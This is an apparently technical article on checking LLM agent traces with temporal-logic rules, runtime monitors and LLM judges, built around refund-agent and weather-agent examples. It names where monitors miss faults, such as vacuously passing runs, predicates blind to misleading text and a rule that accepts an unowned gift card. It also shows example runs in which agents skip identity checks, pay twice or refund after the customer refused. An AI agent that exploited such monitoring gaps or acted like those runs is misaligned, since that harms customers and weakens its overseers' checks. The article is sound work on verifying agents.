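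A reference can require that the agent call no tools. Pydantic gives a score of 0 when only one sequence is empty, so the Red Hat agent that searched the web whenever a user wrote "Hello" would fail against an empty reference. In *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for Java agents, an empty reference instead turns off the sequence comparison, so the unnecessary search would pass unless the developer listed the search tool as forbidden.

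That framework also lets developers list tools that must not be repeated. If they add `refund` to this list and use in-order matching with R1, the test accepts R3 and rejects R6. The improvement comes from this separate rule about payments rather than from the reference.

The reference can be as short as two calls, `verify, refund`. In-order matching then accepts R2 and R3 and rejects R5, without specifying anything about the other tools. But it also rejects R4, because it requires a refund even when the customer declines. And if the shop allows refunds for several orders in one run, in-order matching accepts `refund, verify, refund`, even though the first refund comes before the identity check. The temporal rule `G(refund → O verify)` gives the right answer in both cases, because it checks every refund separately and requires nothing when there is none.

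## Writing temporal expressions

Developers write temporal rules either in temporal logic or in a notation that describes sequences of events, much as a regular expression describes sequences of characters. Oroboro, the Python package that Sheffler presents in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, uses a sequence notation.

### Oroboro's operators

An Oroboro expression starts at one event of a trace and either matches a stretch of events or fails. Its smallest part is a predicate, written `Pred(fn)`, where `fn` is a Python function that returns true or false at the current event. The function can read any state in the running program. Each sampling event moves the expression forward by one step. The hardware language *e* also has sampling events, according to ASIC World.

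Six operators combine predicates into longer expressions:

- `a + b` (concatenation) matches if `a` matches and `b` matches from the event after `a` ends.
- `a >> b` (conditional) matches if `a` fails, or if `a` matches and `b` matches from the next event.
- `a | b` (alternation) matches if either side matches.
- `a & b` (conjunction) matches if both sides match with the same start and the same end.
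- `a / b` (fusion) works like concatenation, but `b` starts on the event where `a` ends instead of the one after.
- `a * n` (repetition) matches `a` exactly n times in a row, and `a * (n, m)` matches it at least n and at most m times.

In R1, which begins with verify, lookup and confirm, `verify + lookup` matches the first two calls. The fusion `(verify + lookup) / (lookup + confirm)` matches the first three because both halves share the lookup. If `+` replaced `/`, the expression would need two lookups.

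In an example from the paper, the predicate `a` is true at events 2, 3, 4 and 6 of an eight-event trace, and `ok` is true at every event. The expression `(a + a) | (a + ok + a)` means two `a`s in a row or two with one event between them. Starting at event 4, the left side fails at event 5, but the right side matches at event 6. Starting at event 6, the left side fails at event 7 and the right side at event 8, so the whole expression does not fail until event 8. Oroboro prints the start and end of every part, so the developer can see where a match failed.

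### Three assertions for three agents

Sheffler tried the language on his three-agent weather example, which comes from a tutorial. The weather agent answers questions with `get_weather` and hands greetings and farewells to the other two agents. They should call `say_hello` or `say_goodbye` and then hand control back. The tutorial gives no strict specification, so Sheffler drew a graph of five states and the moves between them. He could have coded the whole graph as a state machine, but he argues that a complete state machine often specifies too much. He wrote three assertions about parts of it instead:

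```
te1 = xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
te2 = xferToFarewell >> sayGoodbye + xferToWeather
te3 = xferToWeather >> (getWeather | xferToGreeting | xferToFarewell)
```

The first assertion means that after a handover to the greeting agent, the next call must be `say_hello` and the one after that must be a handover to the weather agent. The second does the same for farewells. The third lists what may follow a handover to the weather agent. Oroboro tests each assertion starting at every event in the trace.

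The brackets in `te3` are needed because the expression uses ordinary Python operators, and Python applies `+` before `>>`, and `>>` before `|`. Without the brackets, only `getWeather` would belong to the conditional, and the two handovers would be alternatives to the whole conditional, tested on the current event. The assertion would then reject a correct run in which the weather agent regains control and hands over to the farewell agent.

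The test conversation has two messages. In the first, the user asks for a greeting and then the weather, without naming a city. In the second, the user asks about the weather in New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, the calls were, in order: a handover to the greeting agent, `say_hello`, a handover back, and `get_weather`. This sequence satisfies all three assertions. Sheffler then used a small model, Llama 3.2, in the greeting and farewell agents, and some runs went wrong. The table traces `te1` through one of those runs.

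| Event | Call | `te1` started at event 1 | `te1` started at event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handover to greeting agent | Condition met | |
| 2 | `say_hello` | As required | |
| 3 | Handover to greeting agent | Fails: requires a handover to the weather agent | Condition met |
| 4 | Handover to weather agent | | Fails: requires `say_hello` |
| 5 | `get_weather` | | |

The greeting agent tried to hand control back but named itself as the destination. This one mistake produced two failures, so counting failures would overstate the number of mistakes. After event 3, the agent also told the user that it had no access to current weather data. The user then asked about New York and got a correct answer, so this run would have passed a test that checked only the last reply. The assertions caught the wrong handover but can't catch the misleading message, because no predicate checks the text.

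They also don't require a greeting. If the weather agent ignores that part of the request, `te1` holds vacuously at every event because its condition never arises.

### When "next" is too strict

After a handover to the greeting agent, `te1` requires the next two calls to match exactly. It has the same weakness as exact matching against a reference, but over fewer calls. If `say_hello` times out and the agent calls it again, the assertion fails even though the user gets the greeting and control returns to the weather agent.

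Bounded repetition loosens the assertion:

`xferToGreeting >> sayHello * (1, 3) + xferToWeather`

This accepts one, two or three calls to `say_hello`. Calls to other tools need a further change. Suppose a developer gives the greeting agent a tool that looks up the user's name. The lookup then takes up the step where `te1` requires `say_hello`. The developer can define a predicate `other`, true for any call that the six existing predicates don't cover, and write:

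`xferToGreeting >> (sayHello | other * (1, 2) + sayHello) + xferToWeather`

Up to two other calls may now come before the greeting. A third would still fail the run, and the developer has to set this limit with no clear reason to choose two over three. Replacing `other` with the always-true `ok` would be a mistake, because `ok` would also match a handover to the farewell agent before the greeting.

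The strictness does little harm in the tutorial system, since the greeting agent has almost nothing else to call, but engineers rarely need it in most systems. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) surveyed 555 formal specifications of hardware, protocols, operating systems and other software. It classified 245 as rules that one event must follow another, and found only 8 that required the second event at the next step. Another 41 allowed a gap but prohibited a particular event during it.

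### Conditions on the past

The refund agent's most important rule is that a refund requires an earlier identity check, which is a condition on the past. Oroboro's published operators don't include "once", "eventually" or negation. Negation is easy to add because a predicate is a Python function and can return `not is_refund()`, but a condition on the past is harder to add.

A forward-looking assertion that Oroboro tests from every event can't express the rule that verification must come before a refund. The faulty trace `refund` is the end of the correct trace `verify, refund`, so when Oroboro tests an assertion from the refund, it uses the same events in both. Any assertion that holds from every event in the correct trace therefore also holds from every event in the faulty one.

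One solution is to start the check only at the first event and describe the forbidden opening. Let `early` be true for any call that is neither an identity check nor a refund:

`refund | early * (1, 50) + refund`

Here a match means a violation. In R5, the lookup and the confirmation are both `early`, and the refund completes the match. In R1 and R2, the match fails at `verify`, as intended. But the developer has to set an upper limit, so the rule misses an unchecked refund that comes after 51 other calls. Regular expressions have an operator, `*`, for unlimited repetition. Dwyer and colleagues use it to state the exact condition, which is that a run either has no refund or has an identity check before the first one.

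The other solution is to store the result of the identity check in Python. A hook sets a variable when a check succeeds, and a predicate tests that variable at each refund. This works however far apart the check and the refund are, but the developer must write the state-keeping code by hand. Temporal languages are meant to make such code unnecessary, and temporal logic can express this condition directly.

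### The refund specification

The refund rules below use LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic. De Giacomo and Vardi define it in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* using only two temporal operators, next and until. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for specifying and checking agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) also use LTLf to judge whether an agent's plan is safe.

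Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace than on an infinite sequence. For example, `G F email` means that emails keep coming forever on an infinite sequence, but on a finite trace it means that the last event is an email. Also, `X p` is false at the last event of a finite trace, whatever `p` is, because there is no next event.

"Once" is an addition to this definition. De Giacomo et al. (2020) report in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that formulas with only past operators can express exactly what LTLf can, but that converting them into forward-looking formulas can take a lot of computation. So "once" makes rules shorter without adding new kinds of rule.

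Four rules make up a first specification for the refund agent:

1. `G(refund → O verify)`: every refund has an identity check before it.
2. `G(refund → O confirm)`: every refund has a confirmation request before it.
3. `G(refund → ¬X F refund)`: after a refund, no other refund follows.
4. `F email`: the agent sends an email at some point.

The position of ¬ in the third rule matters. If a run ends with its only refund, `X F refund` is false, so `¬X F refund` is true and the rule correctly accepts the run. The formula `G(refund → X ¬F refund)` would reject the run because it requires a next event.

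The table gives the verdicts on the eight runs, using tool names only.

| Run | Status | Rule 1: identity check | Rule 2: confirmation | Rule 3: one refund | Rule 4: email | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Correct | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |
| R2 | Correct | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |
| R3 | Correct | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |
| R4 | Correct: customer declines | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |
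| R5 | Faulty: no identity check | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Reject |
| R6 | Faulty: pays twice | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Reject |
| R7 | Faulty: customer answered no | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |
| R8 | Faulty: never attempts the task | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Accept |

The specification raises no false alarms but misses two faulty runs, while exact, in-order and any-order matching against R1 each make three or four errors. The rules also show what went wrong in each rejected run.

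R8 passes because it contains no refund for the first three rules to check, and its single call satisfies the fourth. Adding `F lookup` makes R8 fail without changing the results for the other seven runs, which all contain a lookup. But the new rule also rejects `verify, email`, which may be correct if the customer fails the identity check and the agent stops there. When a rule requires an action, the developer has to account for the cases where that action isn't needed. `F lookup` also accepts `lookup, email`, in which the agent reads the order and then gives up.

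The specification also permits everything that no rule forbids. The run `verify, confirm, refund, lookup, email` satisfies all five rules, although the agent issues the refund before it looks up the order. To forbid this, a developer must add `G(refund → O lookup)`.

### Recurring patterns

Most rules use one of a few forms, so developers can often fill in a template instead of composing a formula. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, on the Specification Patterns site, is a catalogue of such templates from Dwyer's group. Some templates use "weak until", written W, where `p W q` means `(p U q) ∨ G p`. The first four formulas below come from the catalogue, and the last is rule 3 in general form.

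| Pattern | Formula | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: p never occurs | `G ¬p` | For an agent that may only answer questions, `G ¬refund` |
| Existence: p occurs | `F p` | `F email` |
| Precedence: s comes before any p | `¬p W s` | `¬refund W verify` |
| Response: s follows every p | `G(p → F s)` | `G(refund → F email)` |
| Bounded count: p occurs at most once | `G(p → ¬X F p)` | `G(refund → ¬X F refund)` |

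The precedence formula is the forward-looking form of rule 1. The response formula corrects a weakness in rule 4, which accepts a run where the agent sends the closing email before it pays. The shop would still keep rule 4, because R4 has no refund but should end with an email.

In the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, 511 of the 555 specifications (92%) matched one of their patterns. Response was the most common, followed by universality (p holds throughout) and absence, and the three together covered about 80%. Only 26 specifications (5%) were precedence rules, compared with two of the four refund rules. The mix may differ for agents because many of their rules concern permission. The researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications, so the sample wasn't fully independent of the catalogue.

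The survey gives some reason to prefer templates. One requirement in the paper, that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors, takes five nested untils in LTL. About 10 of the collected specifications were plainly wrong because the formula either didn't match the description beside it or made no sense. The researchers expected templates to reduce such errors but had not tested this in an experiment with people.

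A template can still be wrong for an agent's trace. The catalogue's formula for a bounded count comes from systems whose states can last several steps, so it counts how often p becomes true. With a limit of one, it would be `¬refund W (refund W G ¬refund)`. The two refunds in R6 are adjacent, so `refund` becomes true once and stays true for two events, and the formula accepts the double payment that rule 3 rejects.

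### Limiting a rule to part of a run

The catalogue gives each pattern five scopes: the whole run, the part before an event, the part after an event, the part between two events, and the part after one event until another. The last two differ if the second event never occurs, in which case "between" imposes no requirement, while "after … until" applies to the rest of the run.

This difference decides whether a rule catches R7, in which the agent pays although the customer said no. The rule needs two predicates on the result of `confirm`: `declined` for a refusal and `accepted` for a yes. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which monitors agents' tool calls, each action takes one position in the trace, and the tool's result joins that position's record when it arrives. With this design, the predicates don't change the number of steps. The rule is:

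`G(declined → (¬refund W accepted))`

After a refusal, the agent may not pay until the customer accepts, so a customer who declines and then changes their mind can still get the refund. R7 breaks this rule, while R4 satisfies it because the agent never pays. With the "between" scope, the rule would be `G((declined ∧ F accepted) → (¬refund U accepted))`. R7 would then pass, because the customer never accepts and `F accepted` is therefore false.

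With this rule and `F lookup`, the specification gives the right verdict on all eight runs. Because the rules were written to fit these runs, this result is only weak evidence that they would work on new ones.

### DECLARE

Business-process researchers developed a similar set of templates for work such as handling insurance claims, where staff may do many steps in any order. Their language, DECLARE, allows any sequence of steps that breaks no constraint. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) describe its use from process design to the analysis of recorded data. Each template has a graphical symbol and a temporal-logic formula, so a user can connect two activities in a diagram without writing the formula.

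*Declarative Process Model with Declare Language* divides the templates into four groups. Existence constraints concern one activity, such as "the agent sends an email". Relation constraints make one activity depend on another, as in precedence and response. Mutual relation constraints make two activities depend on each other. For example, succession would require a refund after every acceptance and an acceptance before every refund. Negation constraints forbid one activity if another occurs, as in "no refund after a refusal".

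DECLARE also has stricter versions of its relations. Chain response requires the second activity at the very next step, as Oroboro's `>>` does. Alternate precedence requires a fresh first activity for every second one. This helps if the shop allows refunds for several orders in one conversation. Rule 3 would reject the second refund, and rule 2 alone would let one confirmation cover them all. The developer can keep rule 2 and replace rule 3 with:

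`G(refund → ¬X(¬confirm U refund))`

After a refund, the agent may not issue another without a confirmation in between. R6 still fails. But a run passes if the customer confirms order A, the agent refunds order B, the customer confirms order B, and the agent refunds order A. It passes because these predicates don't identify which order is confirmed or refunded.

### Rules about data

First-order temporal logic solves this problem by adding variables. Suppose an agent pays invoices and needs approval for each payee. Let `pay(x)` be true when the agent pays x, `approve(x)` when a manager approves payments to x, and D the set of payees in the trace:

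`∀x ∈ D: G(pay(x) → O approve(x))`

The symbol ∀ means "for every". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), an agent-checking language that draws on DECLARE, evaluates formulas containing ∀ by substitution. The program collects the values from the trace, puts each one in place of x, and checks each resulting formula separately. In the trace `approve(Ann), pay(Ann), pay(Bob)`, the formula holds for Ann and fails for Bob.

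*VIGIL* (2026), which checks the recorded behaviour of agent skills, builds its rules from the same elements: patterns that select events, temporal forms that specify their order, and variables that require two events to share a value. For example, a rule can use a variable to count a security scan only if it covered the file that the agent later opens.

Two tools may identify the same thing differently. If the approval tool takes an invoice number and the payment tool takes an account number, comparing their arguments would never find a match. *MENTOR* (2026) therefore gives each tool a rule that computes a common key from the call's arguments and, once available, its result. One call can produce several keys, which a batch payment would need. The program computes the keys before the call and again after it, because some identifiers, such as a new order number, exist only in the result.

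Other facts never appear in the trace. In *τ*-bench's shop, the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else, but the trace may not show who owns an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, therefore let a rule query the shop's data. The agent may read an order only if it has already found a customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer. A simple precedence rule would require only that the customer be identified first, so an identified customer could ask about someone else's order.

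Even this careful rule differs from the policy it translates. The policy also allows identification by name and postcode, but the published formula covers only the email search, so by itself it would reject a correct run that used the other method. A second rule in the paper is too permissive. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains `gift_card`, without checking that the customer has that card. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a made-up card would pass. More expressive rules can describe a policy more closely, but each extra condition can also be mistranslated.

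### Rules about time

An approval may also expire. Metric temporal logic adds a time limit to the operators. If approvals last for 24 hours, the payee rule becomes:

`∀x ∈ D: G(pay(x) → O≤24h approve(x))`

The formula `O≤24h p` is true at event i if p is true at some event j, with j ≤ i and tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ 24 hours, where t is an event's timestamp. If a manager approves Ann at 9:00 on Monday, the agent may pay her at 8:30 on Tuesday but not at 10:00. A new approval at 15:00 on Monday would permit both payments. The formula limits only the elapsed time, so any number of calls may come between the approval and the payment.

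The rule doesn't cover a manager who withdraws an approval an hour after giving it, because the original approval is still less than 24 hours old. The developer would need another rule, of the same form as the one for a customer's refusal, saying that once approval for a payee is withdrawn, the agent must not pay that payee until there is a new approval.

Time limits can also apply to future events. `G(refund → F≤1h email)` requires an email within an hour of each refund. In a finished trace, the timestamps show whether the agent met the deadline. During a run, the deadline can pass without any event taking place, so a monitor triggered by tool calls also needs a timer. Without one, it would detect a missing email late or not at all.

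## Evaluating a rule on finished and unfinished runs

A program checks a rule by reading the trace one event at a time. It doesn't need to store the whole trace, because only a few facts about the past can still affect the result. For example, rule 1 of the refund specification requires an identity check before any refund, so the program only has to record whether a check has taken place and whether the agent has already broken the rule.

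### From a rule to a state machine

A state machine holds such facts as a small set of states and moves between them as events arrive. The machine for rule 1 starts in "not verified":

| Current state | After `verify` | After `refund` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not verified | Verified | Violated | Not verified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

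R5 consists of lookup, confirm, refund and email. The machine stays in "not verified" for the first two events and enters "violated" at the refund. It remains there because no later call can undo the unchecked refund.

Rule 3 forbids a second refund, so its machine counts refunds and needs the states "no refund", "one refund" and "violated". The table shows both machines running on R6, in which the agent issues two refunds.

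| Event | Call | Rule 1: identity check | Rule 3: one refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify | Verified | No refund |
| 2 | lookup | Verified | No refund |
| 3 | confirm | Verified | No refund |
| 4 | refund | Verified | One refund |
| 5 | refund | Verified | Violated |
| 6 | email | Verified | Violated |

Because each rule has its own machine, the program can report which rule the agent broke and at which event.

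Developers don't have to draw these machines by hand. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a procedure that builds one from any LTL formula:

1. Build one automaton that accepts every infinite sequence satisfying the formula, and a second that accepts every infinite sequence breaking it.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some continuation.
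3. Convert both automata so that each event leads to exactly one state, and run them side by side.
4. If the first automaton is in an unmarked state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the verdict is "violated". If the second is in an unmarked state, no continuation can break it, so the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the formula is still undecided.
5. Merge states that behave identically, which gives the smallest possible machine.

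In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and his co-authors tested the procedure on 97 formulas from the collection behind Dwyer's pattern catalogue. For the 54 that produced a usable monitor, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, so the worst case seems to matter little in practice.

Another method, called progression, rewrites the formula after each event into one that the rest of the run must satisfy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression to monitor language-model agents. In the table, φ′ is the rewritten φ after the event.

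| Formula | What remains after the event |
|---|---|
| `p` | True if p holds at the event, otherwise false |
| `X φ` | φ |
| `G φ` | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| `F φ` | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| `φ U ψ` | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The rule `G(refund → F email)` requires an email after every refund. A lookup leaves the formula unchanged. A refund turns it into `F email ∧ G(refund → F email)`, and an email turns it back into the original. The remaining formula shows a developer what the agent still has to do. Developers can also add a rule without rebuilding an automaton.

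However, progression can recognise a violation late. Suppose a formula requires both `F email` and `G ¬email`. No run can satisfy it, but a lookup leaves both parts unchanged, so the monitor reports "undecided" until the agent sends an email. Alamdari and colleagues accept this limitation and cite an earlier argument that such formulas rarely occur in real specifications.

### What changes when a run ends

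In standard LTL, every event has a successor, but the last event of a finished run has none. Repeating that event forever would give it a successor but cause errors. If a run ends with its only refund, for example, the repetition would count as a second refund and break rule 3.

LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi defined in 2013, instead evaluates formulas on a finite trace e₁, …, eₙ. At the last event, "next" can then have two meanings:

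- Strong next: `X p` is true at event i if i < n and p is true at event i + 1.
- Weak next: `N p` is true at event i if i = n or p is true at event i + 1.

Weak next, `N p`, is short for `¬X ¬p`. It is equivalent to `X p` on an infinite sequence, since there is no last event. On the run verify, lookup, confirm, refund, `G(refund → X email)` fails because no email follows the refund, while `G(refund → N email)` holds because it requires the next event to be an email only if there is a next event.

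Strong next therefore suits duties and weak next suits prohibitions. Rule 3 is a prohibition, and its formula, `¬X F refund`, is equivalent to the weak-next formula `N G ¬refund`, which means that if any events follow, none of them is a refund.

LTLf can't express everything a regular expression can. For example, it can't require an even number of lookups. Few agent policies depend on whether a count is even, so this limit should rarely matter. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that regular expressions have no direct operators for "not" and "and", which makes them awkward for writing rules.

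When a run ends, each state of the machine needs a final yes or no. For rule 1, "not verified" counts as satisfied because the agent finished without issuing a refund. The machine for the similar formula `¬refund U verify` has the same three states, but "not verified" counts as a failure because `U` (until) requires the identity check to occur. R8, whose only call is an email, therefore satisfies rule 1 and violates the second formula. While the run is still in progress, both formulas give the same result.

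### Verdicts during a run

An unfinished run may not contain enough events to determine whether a rule holds. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation satisfies it, violated if every continuation breaks it, and undecided otherwise. With only two verdicts, a developer couldn't distinguish a rule that the agent hasn't broken yet from one that it can no longer break.

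The table gives the verdicts for R1 at three points in the run and after it ends.

| Rule | After `confirm` | After `refund` | After `email` | Run over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G(refund → O verify)` | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Holds |
| `F email` | Undecided | Undecided | Satisfied | Holds |
| `G(refund → ¬X F refund)` | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Holds |
| `G(refund → F email)` | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Holds |

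The last two rules both stay undecided, but a second refund would settle the third as violated, while nothing can settle the fourth as long as the run continues. The fourth has the same form as "every request is eventually answered", `G(request → F answer)`. If a request is open, an answer may still come. If the agent has answered every request, a new one may arrive and go unanswered.

Bauer and his co-authors call a rule monitorable if, after any sequence of events, some further events could produce a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are rules such as `F email` that a finite run can confirm. Some rules outside both groups are also monitorable, such as "The agent pays exactly once". No finite run can confirm this rule, because another payment may follow, and a run without a payment can't refute it, because one may still come. The rule is monitorable because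 the agent could make two more payments at any point, which would violate it.

Rules that never get a definite verdict are common. Of the 97 formulas in the test, 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "undecided". Response rules, which have the same form as the request example, were the most common pattern in Dwyer's survey and probably account for many of these. This is a serious problem for a server that never stops, but every rule gets a yes or no once an agent's run ends. A deadline also helps, because a request still open after an hour has definitely broken a one-hour limit.

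For agents, a more informative version of "undecided" includes the verdict the rule would get if the run ended now. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. In R1, `G(refund → F email)` is currently satisfied until the refund, currently violated from the refund until the email, and currently satisfied again afterwards. While the rule is currently violated, a developer can see that the agent still has to email the customer, which the three-verdict table doesn't show.

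All of this assumes the program can detect when a run has ended. Suppose the server crashes in R1 just after the refund. The trace contains no email, so `F email` fails if the program treats the run as finished, and is undecided otherwise. The recorder should therefore write a final event with the reason the run stopped, so that developers can distinguish an agent that left out the email from one that was stopped before it could send it.

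Once a second refund has broken rule 3, a third one doesn't change the verdict. To count repeated violations, Alamdari's team uses a version of its monitor that restarts a rule after each definite verdict. This can cause false alarms, because the monitor also restarts the rule after a "satisfied" verdict. With `¬refund W verify`, the forward-looking form of rule 1, the identity check in R1 satisfies the rule and the monitor restarts it. The restart erases the record of the check, so the monitor reports the refund as a violation. Developers can avoid this by restarting only after violations, or by using a predicate that stays true once the customer has passed the check.

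### When a rule holds because nothing happened

R8 satisfies the first three refund rules vacuously, meaning only because no refund occurred. R4 also satisfies them vacuously, but there the lack of a refund is correct because the customer declined. Rejecting every vacuous result would therefore mean rejecting a correct run.

A better remedy is to report each rule's verdict with the number of times its condition occurred. The table gives both for the refund rules, whose condition is a refund, and for the previous section's rule against payment after a refusal.

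| Run | Status | Refunds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| R4 | Correct: customer declines | 0 | 1 |
| R5 | Faulty: no identity check | 1 | 0 |
| R6 | Faulty: pays twice | 2 | 0 |
| R7 | Faulty: customer answered no | 1 | 1 |
| R8 | Faulty: never attempts the task | 0 | 0 |

R4 and R8 now look different because the refusal rule applied in R4 and the agent obeyed it, while none of these rules applied in R8. Two zeros don't prove a fault, because a customer may only have asked where a parcel was. But if the tester's scripted customer asked for a refund, they are a reason to read the trace.

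The counts also give a fairer failure rate. The agent broke the refusal rule in one of eight runs, but customers refused in only two of them, so it failed half the time the rule applied. If a condition never occurs in a whole test suite, either the tests never create the situation or the predicate doesn't recognise it. A count of zero would have revealed the problem with the keyword list that found no payments in the eight runs.

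Developers should name a rule's condition explicitly, because the number of times it occurs in a run depends on how they write the rule. `G(refund → O verify)` is logically equivalent to `G(¬O verify → ¬refund)`, which forbids a refund at any event before the identity check. In R8, the condition of the first formula never occurs, but the condition of the second occurs once, at the email. Counting the second condition would make the rule look tested even though R8 contains no refund.

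### Asking a language model whether the rule held

A developer could give a language model the trace and the rule in plain English and ask for a verdict, instead of running a state machine. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which a language model decides only which predicates are true at each step and a program evaluates the formula.

They had several agents perform tasks in three simulated environments while following a list of rules. One was a logistics puzzle with 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The others were a cooking game with four rules and a science game with five. The researchers then tested four ways of finding the violations in the action logs:

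- A model judges the log from the rules alone.
- A model also sees one to three examples of obeying or breaking each rule.
- A model sees the examples and a trusted list of the predicates that are true at each step.
- A model labels the individual steps, and the monitor does the rest.

Over 40 runs, the monitor with a model as labeller had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. With the monitor, even small labelling models scored higher than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges the correct predicates didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they were poor at combining events over time even when each event was correctly identified for them.

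The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, because the researchers got the right answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels. The scores therefore measure agreement with the formula. The researchers translated the rules for the cooking and science games into LTL by hand, and if a translation differed from the English rule, a judge that applied the English rule correctly would lose marks.

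Labelling also worked less well in the logistics puzzle than in the two games.

| Labelling model | Logistics | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the logistics puzzle, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong whichever model produced them. Even at 98% accuracy per label, a run that needs 50 labels has about a 64% chance of at least one mistake, if the mistakes are independent. Many mistakes won't affect a verdict, but a single mistake can change one. If the labeller misses the identity check in R1, the machine for rule 1 stays in "not verified" and raises a false alarm at the refund. The refund agent can avoid most of this risk because its tool names identify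 most events without a model. It needs a labeller only for predicates about free text, such as whether the customer's reply was a refusal.

### Distance, number of rules and wording

A second set of experiments tested the judges' temporal reasoning on invented traces, where recognising events was trivial. Each step described a random animal, shape, colour and number. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule was `F(A ∧ X F B)`, meaning that A occurs and B occurs at a later step. The complex rule branched into 16 permitted sequences of events.

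The researchers varied the gap between relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models also lost accuracy as the gap grew. Accuracy showed the same pattern when the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20, and when each step described more objects. The gap doesn't affect the state machine for a simple rule, which stays in the same state however many irrelevant events arrive.

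These results don't isolate distance as the cause, because the traces also became longer as the gap grew. The models named in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, so accuracy may fall at different points for current models. The models also had to answer without tools. A model that can run code could write a monitor to check the trace.

The researchers wrote seven rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added, and tested them on 200-step traces. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy across models and rules.

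Wording can still change what a rule means. One informal version is "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears." The precise version adds that a circle must eventually appear. A trace with a square but no fox or circle breaks the precise version, but many readers would say it obeys the informal one. This is the difference between until and weak until, and a judge can't tell which to apply if the developer hasn't decided.

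*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports a similar comparison on customer-service procedures. When a second model judged every call, it blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. Monitors compiled from temporal rules also blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, and the agent completed 90% of permitted ones. The monitors' results varied by at most 0.4 percentage points between repeated trials, compared with 2 to 4 points for methods that relied on a model. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and the monitor builds on the company's open-source software, so an independent replication would be useful.

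Model judges can still do better when a violation depends on meaning. On R-Judge, the collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the same monitor reached an F1 of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o. But AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini model to judge each record with the help of retrieved past cases, did better still. The unsafe records that the monitor missed were dangerous because of what the text meant, which its predicates on tool calls couldn't detect.

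## Learning a behaviour model from passing runs

To write a temporal rule, someone has to know the policy and state it precisely. If developers have no such rules but have runs they trust, a program can build a behaviour model from those runs and check new runs against it. Sharma and colleagues do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, with a method that needs only 2 to 10 passing runs.

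### Finding the states that every run needs

In their example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for text across files. In two of the three training runs, a loading screen appears after the launch. In the third, the main window opens immediately. All three runs are correct, so a good test should accept a new run with or without the loading screen.

The method has four steps:

1. Record the runs. Each screenshot is a state, and each click or keystroke leads to the next state. The program stores each run as a prefix tree, a graph in which sequences share nodes for as long as they begin the same way. A tree built from one run is just a chain.
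2. Merge states that show the same thing. The program compares two screenshots using a perceptual hash, a structural similarity score and the share of changed pixels. If all three clearly agree, it merges the states. If they don't, it asks a multimodal model such as GPT-5.1 whether the differences matter. According to the prompt, a changed timestamp doesn't matter but a different error message on a form does.
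3. Find the states that every successful path passes through.
4. Check whether a new run reaches these states in order and ends in the right one.

The third step uses dominators, a concept from compiler design. A state d dominates a state s if every path from the start to s passes through d. The program can calculate Dom(s), the set of states that dominate s, from the states that lead directly to s:

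Dom(s) = {s} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p), over all states p with an edge to s

The calculation starts with Dom(start) = {start} and repeats until the dominator sets stop changing. In the merged VS Code graph, both the launch and the loading screen lead to the main window. The loading screen is in its own dominator set but not in the launch's, so the intersection excludes it. The essential states are the Start menu, the launch, the main window, the search dialog and the results.

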